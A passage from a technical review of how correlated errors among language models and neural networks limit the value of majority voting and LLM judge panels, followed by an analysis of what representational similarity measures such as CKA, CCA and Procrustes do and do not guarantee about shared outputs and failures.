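$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.18$$

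Five judges provide 1.96 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation raises this number toward a limit of 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The number describes the variance of an average, not the accuracy of a majority vote, so Kohli also measured how often the panel's majority was right. It was right on 72.0 percent of items, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. In a simulation where judges with the same individual error patterns voted independently, the majority was right on about 94 percent. Weighting the real judges by accuracy barely helped. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1 percent of items.

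The judges' average error rate was about 32 percent. Under the formula for joint failure, two typical judges both err on roughly 19 percent of items, compared with 11 percent if their errors were independent. When one errs, the other also errs 59 percent of the time.

Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Errors correlated at 0.44 for the two OpenAI models and the two Meta models, and at 0.39 on average for judges from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the average to 0.46. The results were similar on two other sets of sentences and on a task in which the judges chose the better of two chatbot replies.

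### Questions that are hard for every model

Models can fail together merely because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get 10 percent of questions wrong on the easy half of a test and 50 percent wrong on the hard half. If they err independently within each half, both fail on 1 percent of the easy questions and 25 percent of the hard ones, or 13 percent overall. Each model's overall error rate is 30 percent, so their errors have a correlation of 0.19, even though on any given question one model's failure doesn't make the other's more likely.

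Kohli tested this explanation by dividing the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, then shuffling each judge's errors within each group. This keeps any correlation caused by differences in difficulty between groups and removes the rest. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Even on the items where at least 80 percent of annotators agreed, the nine judges provided only 2.67 effective votes. So difficulty for humans explains little of the correlation, but some items may be easy for people and hard for language models.

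Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, measured difficulty for language models instead. They compared 18 models, the newest of which were GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 questions about biology and psychology. For each pair of models, they took a question's difficulty to be the share of the other 16 models that got it wrong. From this they estimated how likely each model in the pair was to fail, and compared actual joint failures with those expected from independent models:

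$$\mathrm{BEI}(i,j)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t\left(Y_{i,t}Y_{j,t}-\hat p_{i,t}\,\hat p_{j,t}\right)$$

Here *Y* is 1 if a model fails on question *t* and 0 otherwise, *p̂* is its estimated chance of failing, and *a<sub>t</sub>* is the share of other models that answered correctly. The weight *a<sub>t</sub>* makes joint failures on easy questions count for more. If two models each had a 10 percent chance of failing on a question and failed independently, both would fail 1 percent of the time. A higher rate over many such questions suggests that something other than question difficulty links their failures.

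Some pairs showed a statistically significant excess after correction for the number of pairs tested. The excess was strong within the Llama family, but some pairs of models from different companies also showed a significant one, including pairs among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The two ways of measuring difficulty give different results when all models share a failure. If every model misreads a certain kind of sentence that people find easy, Kohli's method counts this as correlation, while the method of Kuai and colleagues counts it as difficulty because the other 16 models fail too. Their method therefore detects only what a pair shares beyond what most models share. If all capable models converge on the same representation, one would expect failures common to all of them, and this method would remove those failures. Kohli's method would keep them, along with failures on sentences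 that are hard for any language model, whatever its representation.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty was not a significant cause of the capability trend they had reported.

### Attractive wrong options

The random baselines for same-wrong-answer agreement assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, but test writers often include one that looks right. If models choose wrong option *k* with probability *π<sub>k</sub>* when they fail, two models that choose independently still match with probability

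$$c=\sum_k \pi_k^2$$

If two models choose independently among three equally attractive wrong options, they pick the same one a third of the time. If one option attracts 75 percent of wrong answers and the others 12.5 percent each, they agree 59 percent of the time, almost the 60 percent that Kim and colleagues found on Helm. Attractive wrong options could therefore account for nearly all of the average agreement there, without any special connection between particular models. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some may be closer to correct and more accurate models may prefer those. Such a preference could also partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy.

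Kuai and colleagues estimated how attractive each wrong option was from the other models' choices, then counted only the agreement between two models beyond what this attractiveness predicted. Some pairs still showed significant agreement, though fewer than in the test of joint failure. Most of these were pairs of closed models, whose weights are not public. Attractive wrong options therefore don't fully explain the agreement, at least for these pairs.

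Asking questions without options also helps exclude this explanation, because there is no printed wrong answer to attract the models. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They measured each error in powers of ten and averaged the errors over about 350 answers from each model to each question. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After the researchers removed that trend, the models' average errors on individual questions still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69, so the models usually missed in the same direction on the same questions.

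As a result, averaging helped little. A team of 30 copies of one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent, compared with at least 74 percent if the copies' errors had been independent and centred on the truth. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 percent relative to teams of copies of a single model, but no mixture did significantly better than a team of copies of the best model. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that the correlations don't identify a cause. Similar training text would produce them, and so would the way the questions were written.

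Knowing which models share errors also seems to add little to the accuracy of a vote. Kuai and colleagues combined three judges and raised accuracy from 84.7 to 88.1 percent by giving more accurate judges more weight. When they also reduced the weight of judges that shared errors with each other or with the model under review, accuracy rose only to 88.2 percent.

### Errors in the answer key

If the answer key is wrong and two models both answer correctly, the test records a joint failure with matching answers. These false failures make up a larger share of recorded joint failures as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 5 percent of questions, and two models each err independently on 40 percent. Genuine joint failures where the key is right then make up 15.2 percent of all questions, and false ones add 1.8 percent. If two stronger models each err on only 5 percent, genuine joint failures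 fall to 0.2 percent of questions, while false ones rise to 4.5 percent. Nearly all of the stronger models' recorded joint failures would then be on questions that both answered correctly. Label errors could therefore make models' errors look more correlated as capability rises, even if the models were independent.

Fortuna and Bertalanič checked for faulty labels and flagged 5.5 percent of their questions as possible label errors. Removing those questions changed the average error per question by only 5.3 percent, so faulty labels are not the main source of the correlation they found. But their models came within a factor of about three of the correct answer on only 12 to 34 percent of questions. On a test where models get almost everything right, a similar number of bad labels could matter far more.

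A related problem affects a third dataset that Kim and colleagues collected, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions. Kim and colleagues subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. But both differences include the same human rating, so they would correlate at 0.5 even if the two models and the person all gave random, unrelated ratings with the same spread. The correlation of 0.65 is therefore weaker evidence of shared error than it appears.

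### Predicting shared failure from unrelated text

Tieman and Markou used a baseline for attractive wrong options in a larger comparison of 38 models, from older ones such as GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.6. The models answered each question from ten benchmarks five times. For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou took all the cases in which at least one was wrong and calculated the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. They called this correlated wrong-answer agreement, or CWA. Its expected value is

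$$\mathrm{CWA}^{\mathrm{exp}}_{ij}=\frac{p_ip_j}{p_i+p_j-p_ip_j}\;\bar h_{-ij}$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* and *p<sub>j</sub>* are the two models' error rates, and *h̄* is the average chance that two wrong answers from the other 36 models match. They then rescaled the excess over this value in the same way as error consistency does.

In the example of 100 questions, at least one model is wrong on 28 questions and both choose the same wrong option on 9, so CWA is 0.32. If wrong answers from other models match a third of the time, the expected value is 0.04 and the rescaled excess is 0.30. If they match 60 percent of the time, the excess is 0.27. The correction has little effect here because most of the excess comes from how often the two models fail together, not from which wrong option they choose. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their measure combines failing together with choosing the same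 wrong option. It also uses each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for every model still add to the excess.

Their main aim was to predict this excess without any benchmark answers. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared the texts with a compression program. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed length of a text and *xy* is two texts joined together, the distance between the texts is

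$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y)=\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

Two texts that repeat the same patterns compress well together, so the distance between them is small. To exclude similarities due only to character frequencies, the researchers shuffled the bytes of every response, recomputed the distances, and removed the part of the original distances that the shuffled ones could predict.

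Models whose texts were further apart by this measure shared fewer failures. The rank correlation was −0.216, with a 95 percent interval from −0.309 to −0.122, after controlling for the two models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, though the interval excluded zero on only four. The average excess was 0.167 for pairs with the most similar texts and 0.086 for pairs with the least similar, but it was almost the same whether or not a pair's responses were similar in meaning.

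A rank correlation of −0.216 accounts for less than 5 percent of the variation in ranks left after the controls. It can help decide which of many pairs to test first, but it can't show that a particular pair will fail independently. The interval around the average reflects only how much the estimate varied between the ten benchmarks, all of which used the same 38 models. For the interval on each benchmark, Tieman and Markou resampled whole models rather than pairs. Each model appears in 37 of the 703 pairs, so treating the pairs as independent observations would have made those results look more certain than they are. The measure compares texts rather than activations, so it doesn't show whether internal similarity would predict better.

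### Code, where stronger models differ more

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the opposite relationship between capability and shared failure in computer programs written by models. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, they had twelve models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3.2, write solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages. The question comes from a proposal in software engineering to have several teams write the same program separately, so that a majority vote can mask each team's mistakes. In the 1980s, an experiment by Knight and Leveson showed that programs from separate teams of people often fail on the same inputs.

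If two programs fail *F<sub>i</sub>* and *F<sub>j</sub>* of *T* tests independently, they will share *F<sub>i</sub>F<sub>j</sub>* / *T* failures on average. The researchers subtracted this number from the actual number of shared failures, then divided the difference by the standard deviation of shared failures under independence. The result equals the correlation between the programs' failures multiplied by √(*T* − 1), so with ten tests it can't exceed 3.

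The average over all pairs was 2.04, far from independence. But the stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.80, while two weak models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, scored 2.40. With ten tests, these scores would correspond to correlations of about 0.27 and 0.80.

This does not directly contradict the leaderboard studies, because they measure different things. The score for code compares failures among the tests for one problem, so it doesn't account for some problems being harder than others. It is also defined only when both programs fail at least one test, and more than three quarters of the programs that GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3.2 contributed to the analysis had no failures. The capability trend rests on only a few strong models, but it is still evidence against a general rule that models'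 errors become more alike as they improve. Stronger models may have more room to differ on code, because a program can go wrong in many ways while a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers.

Failures were more alike on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where the average score rose to 3.39. Part of that rise probably comes from the measure itself. Each problem had about 20 edge-case tests, twice the number of ordinary tests, which raises the maximum score from 3 to about 4.4.

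Taking a majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 for a single program to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain the researchers calculated for independent failures. The figure was only 24 percent when all five programs came from the same model. The researchers also inspected the faulty programs by hand and found that programs that failed different sets of tests often contained the same underlying mistake. Low overlap in failed tests may therefore overstate how different two models' errors are.

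## What similar representations guarantee about outputs

If two networks have exactly the same representation of an input and exactly the same readout, they give the same output. Klabunde and colleagues noted that two networks with different outputs must therefore differ at some layer or in the readout. Similarity scores establish much less than an exact match, because they measure approximate similarity, average it over many inputs, and leave out the readout.

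For linear readouts, one can calculate how much approximate likeness is worth. Let *r* be one network's representation of an input and *s* the other's, after the rotation that best aligns them. If their readouts are the matrices *W* and *V* (with *V* rotated to match), their scores for the labels differ by

$$Wr-Vs=W(r-s)+(W-V)s$$

The length of this difference is at most *ε* = ‖*W*‖ ‖*r* − *s*‖ + ‖*W* − *V*‖ ‖*s*‖, where ‖*W*‖ is the largest factor by which *W* can stretch a vector. The gap between any two labels' scores can differ between the two networks by at most √2 *ε*. If one network's top label leads every other label by more than √2 *ε*, both networks choose it.

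This guarantee covers a single input, and it holds only if the networks have similar representations of that input, similar readouts and a clear lead for the top answer over the alternatives. Near a decision boundary that lead is small, so even a tiny difference between the networks can change the answer.

### A high score with unrelated errors

Suppose a set of photographs is half cats, labelled +1, and half dogs, labelled −1. Two networks each represent a photograph with two coordinates. The first is brightness, which is identical in both networks, has a variance of 100 and is unrelated to the animal. The second, the animal coordinate, equals the label on 90 percent of photographs in each network and has the wrong sign on the rest. Both readouts use only the sign of the animal coordinate, so each network is right 90 percent of the time.

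If the wrong signs occur independently in the two networks, the animal coordinates have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Brightness is uncorrelated with both, so linear CKA reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{100^2+0.64^2}{100^2+1^2}\approx0.99994$$

The error correlation is 0, and the two networks fail together on 1 percent of photographs. If the wrong signs instead occur on the same photographs, CKA and the error correlation are both 1, and the networks fail together on 10 percent. Joint failures are ten times as common, but CKA has risen by only 0.00006. Even if coin tosses determined one network's animal coordinate, so that it was right only half the time, CKA would still be 0.9999.

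CKA is insensitive here because it squares covariances. Brightness has ten times the standard deviation of the animal coordinate and therefore counts 10,000 times as much. The readout has no such bias, since it can give a large weight to a coordinate that varies little. With a smaller variance for brightness, CKA separates the two cases better:

| Variance of brightness | CKA with independent errors | CKA with identical errors |
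|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99994 | 1 |

*Canonical correlation analysis*, or CCA, removes this dependence on variance. It finds pairs of directions, one in each network, along which the activations correlate most strongly, and ignores how much the activations vary along them. With independent errors, the two correlations in the example are 1 and 0.64, and the mean of their squares is 0.70 regardless of the variance of brightness.

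But CCA gives equal weight to every direction, including those the readout doesn't use. If the networks shared 999 irrelevant coordinates instead of one, the mean would be 0.9994. CCA is also uninformative when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs. Klabunde and colleagues relay the criticism that it then treats all full-rank representations as equivalent.

Neighbour overlap depends on how densely the inputs are packed. Among 1,000 photographs with normally distributed brightness, a photograph's ten nearest neighbours usually have almost the same brightness and the same animal coordinate, so independent errors would lower the overlap to roughly two thirds. With ten shared coordinates like brightness, the photographs would be so far apart that the animal coordinate would rarely affect which ones are nearest, and the overlap would be close to 1 again.

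### What CKA averages over

CKA does have an exact interpretation in terms of readouts, which Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, derived. Take *M* inputs and a target *z* that assigns a number to each. For a network with centred activations *X*, they choose the readout weights *w* that maximise

$$\frac1M z^{\top}Xw-\frac12 w^{\top}G(X)\,w$$

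The first term rewards predictions *Xw* that line up with the target, and the second penalises large weights, with a matrix *G* that sets the kind of penalty. The best weights are *w*\* = *G*(*X*)<sup>−1</sup>*X*<sup>⊤</sup>*z* / *M*. The other network, with activations *Y*, gets its own best weights *v*\* for the same target. Harvey and colleagues then average the inner product of the two networks' predictions over random targets. If *G* penalises all weights equally, the result after normalisation is linear CKA:

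$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\langle Xw^*,Yv^*\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert Xw^*\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert Yv^*\rVert^2}}=\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)$$

If *G* is the covariance matrix of the activations, the result is the mean squared canonical correlation.

The theorem assumes that both readouts are linear and fit the same target under the same kind of penalty. It also assumes that a target's values on different inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Such a target is as likely to give two pictures of the same cat opposite labels as the same label, so it hardly resembles any task networks are trained on. CKA is therefore an average over tasks as well as inputs, and a high value does not bound the disagreement on the worst task or the worst input.

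In the brightness example, the best readouts for the real labels use only the animal coordinates, so their predictions correlate at 0.64. The average correlation over random targets is 0.99994 because brightness causes nearly all the variation in those predictions.

Harvey and colleagues also give a formula for the best and worst targets. They are the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(*K<sub>X</sub>K<sub>Y</sub>* + *K<sub>Y</sub>K<sub>X</sub>*), where *K<sub>X</sub>* = *XG*(*X*)<sup>−1</sup>*X*<sup>⊤</sup> / *M*. In the example, with *G* equal to the identity matrix, the best target is brightness, with an eigenvalue of 10,000, and the worst is the difference between the two animal coordinates, with an eigenvalue of −0.12. For the worst target, one network's readout puts a positive weight on its animal coordinate and the other's puts a negative weight on its own,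 so their predictions correlate at −0.64 even though the networks have a CKA of 0.99994.

The Procrustes distance is stricter. Harvey and colleagues prove that if it is small for suitably normalised representations, the average distance between the two networks' predictions is also small. The converse holds only when the networks' tables of pairwise similarities differ along few directions. But the Procrustes distance also weights differences by their size. In the brightness example with independent errors, it is 0.08 out of a maximum of 1.41.

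Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, considered the worst task instead of the average one. Their distance is the largest root-mean-square difference between the two networks' predictions over all regression tasks of bounded size:

$$d_\lambda(\phi,\psi)=\sup_{\lVert\eta\rVert\le1}\left(\mathbb{E}\left(\beta_\lambda^{\top}\phi(X)-\gamma_\lambda^{\top}\psi(X)\right)^2\right)^{1/2}$$

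Here *φ* and *ψ* are the two representations, centred and scaled to the same overall size, and *η* is the task. The weights *β* and *γ* are the best ridge-regression weights for that task, and *λ* sets the penalty on large weights. Boix-Adserà and colleagues compute the distance by adding up squared disagreements over a complete set of uncorrelated tasks. They present this sum as equal to the worst case, but it can be larger, though never smaller. Harvey and colleagues derive the same quantity as an average over random targets.

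In the brightness example, *λ* determines whether the distance reflects the independent errors. With *λ* = 0.01, predictions on the worst task differ by 0.38 for a target of size 1, and the formula gives 0.54. With *λ* = 1, the penalty almost entirely prevents the readouts from using the animal coordinate, and the difference on the worst task is 0.008.

A small GULP distance bounds the root-mean-square difference between predictions on every task of bounded size, but this is only an average over inputs. Predictions with a root-mean-square difference of 0.1 may differ by 1 on one input in a hundred and agree on the rest. If a classifier is 99 percent accurate, that one percent of inputs could include all its errors.

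### When similarity is sufficient

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call representational similarity sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. This seems to contradict the brightness example, but by "similarity" they mean perfect equivalence, not a high score. Two representations *Z*<sub>1</sub> and *Z*<sub>2</sub> of an input *X* are similar in their sense only if neither reveals anything about the input to someone who already knows the other:

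$$I(X;Z_1\mid Z_2)=0\quad\text{and}\quad I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1)=0$$

Here *I*(*X*; *Z*<sub>1</sub> | *Z*<sub>2</sub>) is how much information about the input *Z*<sub>1</sub> adds once *Z*<sub>2</sub> is known. The representations are functionally similar for a task *Y* if both equations hold with *Y* in place of *X*. If the label is a function of the input, two representations with the same information about the input also have the same information about the label.

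The networks in the brightness example do not meet this condition when their errors are independent. Their animal coordinates agree on only 82 percent of photographs, so knowing one network's representation still leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty about the other's. This uncertainty barely affects CKA because the animal coordinate has little variance.

Almudévar and Ortega also prove a version of the result for *usable information*, the information that predictors from a chosen family, such as linear readouts, can extract. This version requires that maps from the family convert each representation into the other without loss, and that composing two of these maps gives another map in the family. To measure how close two real networks come to lossless conversion, they calculate the share of each representation's variance that the other can predict and take the lower of the two values. The brightness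 example scores 0.994 with linear maps, so this score too can be high when errors are unrelated.

Two networks with perfectly equivalent representations can still give different answers, because the theorem concerns only what readouts could extract. If both readouts were ideal for the same task, they would assign the same probabilities on almost every input, a far stronger condition than agreement on average. But Almudévar and Ortega note that arbitrary readouts need not agree, so two networks may hold identical information about shepherds and foxes and still label them differently.

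Almudévar and Ortega's practical measure of functional similarity also doesn't test whether two networks fail on the same inputs. It uses *stitching*, which trains a map from one network's representation into the other network's readout. They divide the combined network's accuracy by that of the network that supplied the readout, do the same in the other direction, and keep the lower ratio. In the brightness example, the combined network is right 90 percent of the time in either direction, so the ratio is 1 even when the errors are independent. They found that trained vision networks with nearly equivalent representations almost always had a ratio above 0.95, but this shows that stitching preserves accuracy, not that the networks err on the same images.

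Two networks can give the same outputs without having similar representations, because they can encode different irrelevant details. Suppose their animal coordinates are identical, but one network also encodes brightness and the other encodes sharpness, each with variance 100 and unrelated to everything else. The networks give the same answer to every photograph, but their CKA is 0.0001.

### The same function with different representations

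Two networks can also represent the same details and compute the same outputs but have a low CKA. Multiplying the animal coordinate by 100 and dividing its readout weight by 100 changes no outputs, but the CKA between the original network and the altered one is 0.02.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom extends in a two-layer linear network, which computes *W*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub>*x* from an input *x*. For any invertible matrix *Q*,

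$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x=W_2W_1x$$

The hidden representation changes from *W*<sub>1</sub>*x* to *QW*<sub>1</sub>*x*, and the next layer undoes the change, so the output stays the same. CKA also stays the same if *Q* is a rotation, but most invertible matrices stretch some directions more than others, which can change CKA. Hidden layers may also carry inputs that are irrelevant to the task, provided the next layer cancels them.

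Braun and colleagues describe every pair of weight matrices that minimises the squared error on the training data, assuming that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. Most of these solutions allow almost any hidden representation. In one example, a network that had learned a hierarchy of items represented them as points in the shape of an elephant. Networks can also share a hidden representation but compute different functions, because changing only the readout alters the function.

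In the simulations, how well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on which kind of solution each network used, and less on whether the two computed the same function.

If a network minimises the total size of its weights, or the combined size of its hidden activations and readout weights, the training data determine its representation up to rotations and reflections. Two networks that minimise the same quantity on the same data therefore have a CKA of 1 on those data. But the two quantities generally lead to different representations, so a network that minimises one may differ internally from a network that minimises the other, even if their outputs match.

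Braun and colleagues asked what might push networks towards the constrained solutions. Neither good generalisation nor robustness to noise in the inputs does so, because both depend only on the product *W*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub>. Noise in the weights is different. Errors in *W*<sub>2</sub> do more damage when the hidden activations are large, and errors in *W*<sub>1</sub> do more damage when the readout weights are large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is

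$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2+c\right)$$

for *P* training inputs, where *c* does not depend on the choice of solution. To minimise it, a network has to keep its activations and readout weights small, which fixes the representation up to rotations and reflections. So two networks may have similar representations because training favoured robust solutions, as well as because they compute the same thing.

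Part of this also holds for nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden activations into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted label for any training image. That change preserved the labels only on the training set, but others, such as adding neurons with no outgoing weights, preserve the output on every possible input and can still alter the similarities between hidden representations. These results don't show that ordinary training produces such representations, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that training may favour solutions with small weights.

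### From similar outputs to similar representations

Under stronger conditions, identical outputs do determine the representation, up to an invertible linear map. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied models that assign probabilities to labels by

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(f(x)^{\top}g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\left(f(x)^{\top}g(y')\right)}$$

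where *f*(*x*) is the final representation of an input and *g*(*y*) is the readout vector for a label. Language models that predict the next token have this form, and so do many classifiers.

A known theorem applies when two such models give the same probabilities to every label on every input. If one of them also meets a *diversity* condition, then *f*(*x*) = *Af*′(*x*) for some invertible matrix *A*. The condition requires the representations and the differences between readout vectors to each span the whole representation space. The brightness example does not meet it because the readouts ignore brightness, so replacing brightness with sharpness would not change the output. In GPT-2, the condition is easy to satisfy because there are about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. The theorem holds for every input, but *A* can stretch directions, so models with identical outputs can have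 a CKA of 0.02.

Separately trained models almost never have identical outputs, and nearly identical outputs may guarantee nothing about the models' representations. Nielsen and colleagues measured the difference between two models' outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs. This divergence measures how poorly one model's probabilities predict labels drawn from the other's. They proved that the average can be arbitrarily small even when the models' final representations are far from linearly related, provided there are more labels than representation dimensions.

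Their construction places inputs in one cluster per label and arranges the same clusters differently in the second model. As the readout vectors grow longer, both models put nearly all their probability on the same label, and the arrangement of the other clusters hardly affects the probabilities. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. Two such models would make the same errors despite having almost unrelated representations.

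Nielsen and colleagues saw a milder version of this in two training runs of the same small image classifier. One run placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other between automobiles and horses. This difference may affect the networks' errors, because they could assign an unusual truck that falls just outside its own cluster to different classes.

To get a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues replace KL divergence with a distance based on log-probabilities, which is also sensitive to changes among unlikely labels. They rescale each label's log-probabilities by how much they vary, then measure how much the difference between the two models' rescaled values varies across inputs. The distance depends on the largest such variation for any label and on a similar comparison across labels for a chosen set of inputs. If the distance is at most *ε*, the dissimilarity between suitably transformed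 representations is at most 2*Mε*, where *M* is the number of dimensions.

The theorem requires certain covariance matrices to be invertible and the diversity condition to hold for every choice of labels from a set that omits only one label. It controls the output in the worst case over labels, but on average over most inputs. The bound is informative only if *ε* is below 1 / (2*M*), where *M* is the number of dimensions. This limit is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.00012 for 4,096. The two image classifiers had two dimensions, but the distance between them was about 1.55, too large for the bound to be informative.

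Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, gave a simpler bound. Logits are the scores *f*(*x*)<sup>⊤</sup>*g*(*y*) before the model converts them into probabilities. If *d* is the root-mean-square distance between two models' centred logits over the inputs, then

$$m_{\mathrm{CCA}}\ge1-\frac{d^2}{m\,\mu_m}$$

where *m*<sub>CCA</sub> is the mean canonical correlation between the final representations, *m* is their number of dimensions, and *μ<sub>m</sub>* is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of the *m* directions in which they vary. The models must have the same labels and the same number of dimensions, and *μ<sub>m</sub>* must be above zero. Both sides of the bound are averages over inputs. If some direction barely affects the logits, *μ<sub>m</sub>* is tiny and the bound says little unless the logits are almost identical.

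KL divergence can replace *d* only if every label's probability stays above some *τ* between 0 and 1/3. Then *d*² is at most 4(log *τ*)² / *τ* times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, *τ* cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.001 would still allow *d*² to be about 23,000.

The logit bound implies that two models with a low mean canonical correlation at the final layer have substantially different logits, if *μ<sub>m</sub>* is not too small. But that difference may lie entirely among labels that neither model would choose, as in the clusters above. Models with close logits can also choose different labels when the top two scores are nearly tied. The bound therefore doesn't determine whether two models share errors, even when its assumptions hold. It also doesn't cover language models with different token vocabularies, or any layer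 before the last.

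## Tests of whether similarity scores track disagreement

A high similarity score guarantees little about outputs, mainly because it can miss small differences that a readout depends on. The score could still be useful if, in the networks people train in practice, those that differ more internally also tend to differ more in their outputs. Researchers have tested this mostly on image classifiers and small language models.

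### The basic test

Ten trained networks form 45 pairs. For each pair, researchers compute a similarity score from the activations and the share of inputs on which the outputs differ. They then rank the pairs by each number and correlate the two rankings. Here, a correlation of 1 means that pairs with more similar activations always disagree less, and a correlation of 0 means that the score does not help predict which pairs disagree more. The square of the correlation is the share of variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters unexplained.

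Disagreement is not the same as joint failure. If two networks have error rates *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>, and exactly one of them is right on a share *x* of the inputs, then

$$P(\text{both fail})=\frac{e_1+e_2-x}{2}$$

When there are only two possible labels, *x* is the rate of disagreement. Two networks that each err on 20 percent of inputs and disagree on 16 percent must both be wrong on 12 percent. With more labels, networks can also disagree when both are wrong, so disagreement only roughly indicates joint failure. Disagreement is even less reliable as an indicator when accuracy varies between pairs, because less accurate networks can disagree on more inputs.

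The 45 pairs are also not independent observations, since each network appears in nine of them. A single network that differs from all the others in both its activations and its outputs can produce a high correlation by itself.

### Differences in accuracy

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested similarity scores against differences in accuracy, a simpler target than disagreement. They took the most accurate representation in a collection as a reference and checked whether representations scored as less similar to it also differed more from it in accuracy. For some comparisons they used the accuracy of a *probe*, a new linear readout trained on the activations, and for others the accuracy of the whole network on unusual inputs.

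The table gives the rank correlations for three measures. Weighted CCA is a version of canonical correlation analysis that gives more weight to the directions that account for more of the activations. The language models are versions of BERT, an early model from Google.

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining run | Sentiment of sentences (probe) | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
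| Number of directions deleted and pretraining run | Sentiment of sentences (probe) | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning run | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning run | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning run | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Training run of an image classifier | Corrupted photographs | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

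The high correlations in the first two rows come from comparing representations that differ enormously. These comparisons pair an early layer of BERT with a late one, or an intact representation with one that has lost most of its directions, and nobody choosing between models would make them. The other rows compare complete networks that differ only in the randomness of their training, and the correlations there range from 0.57 to almost zero. Ding and colleagues present the last three rows as a challenge for future measures because no existing measure did well on them.

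The similarity scores did better in the third row, which compares 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT whose accuracy on the misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. The scores partly tracked these differences, even though they used only activations on ordinary sentences. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy on the antonym and number tests may have varied too little for the scores to track.

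The researchers also measured how much of a representation they could delete before each score changed noticeably. They removed directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those along which activations varied least, until the score showed a larger difference from the original layer than it usually shows between two separately trained copies. CKA reached this threshold only after 97 percent of the directions were gone, when a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen from 80 percent to 63 percent, with chance at 50 percent. The Procrustes distance reached it at 85 percent, and weighted CCA at about 55 percent.

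None of these correlations concerns shared errors. Two networks that are each right 80 percent of the time have the same accuracy whether they fail on the same inputs or on entirely different ones.

### Disagreement on individual inputs

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested disagreement input by input. Their benchmark covers 24 similarity measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. For this test, they trained ten networks per architecture and dataset, varying only the random seed, and compared activations at the last hidden layer. They measured disagreement by how often two networks chose different labels and by how far apart their predicted probabilities were (the Jensen–Shannon divergence).

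The table shows selected correlations with the second of these for one network in each domain. The graph network classifies photographs on Flickr by their links, BERT classifies the sentiment of film reviews, and ResNet-18 classifies photographs from 100 categories.

| Measure | Graph network | BERT | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
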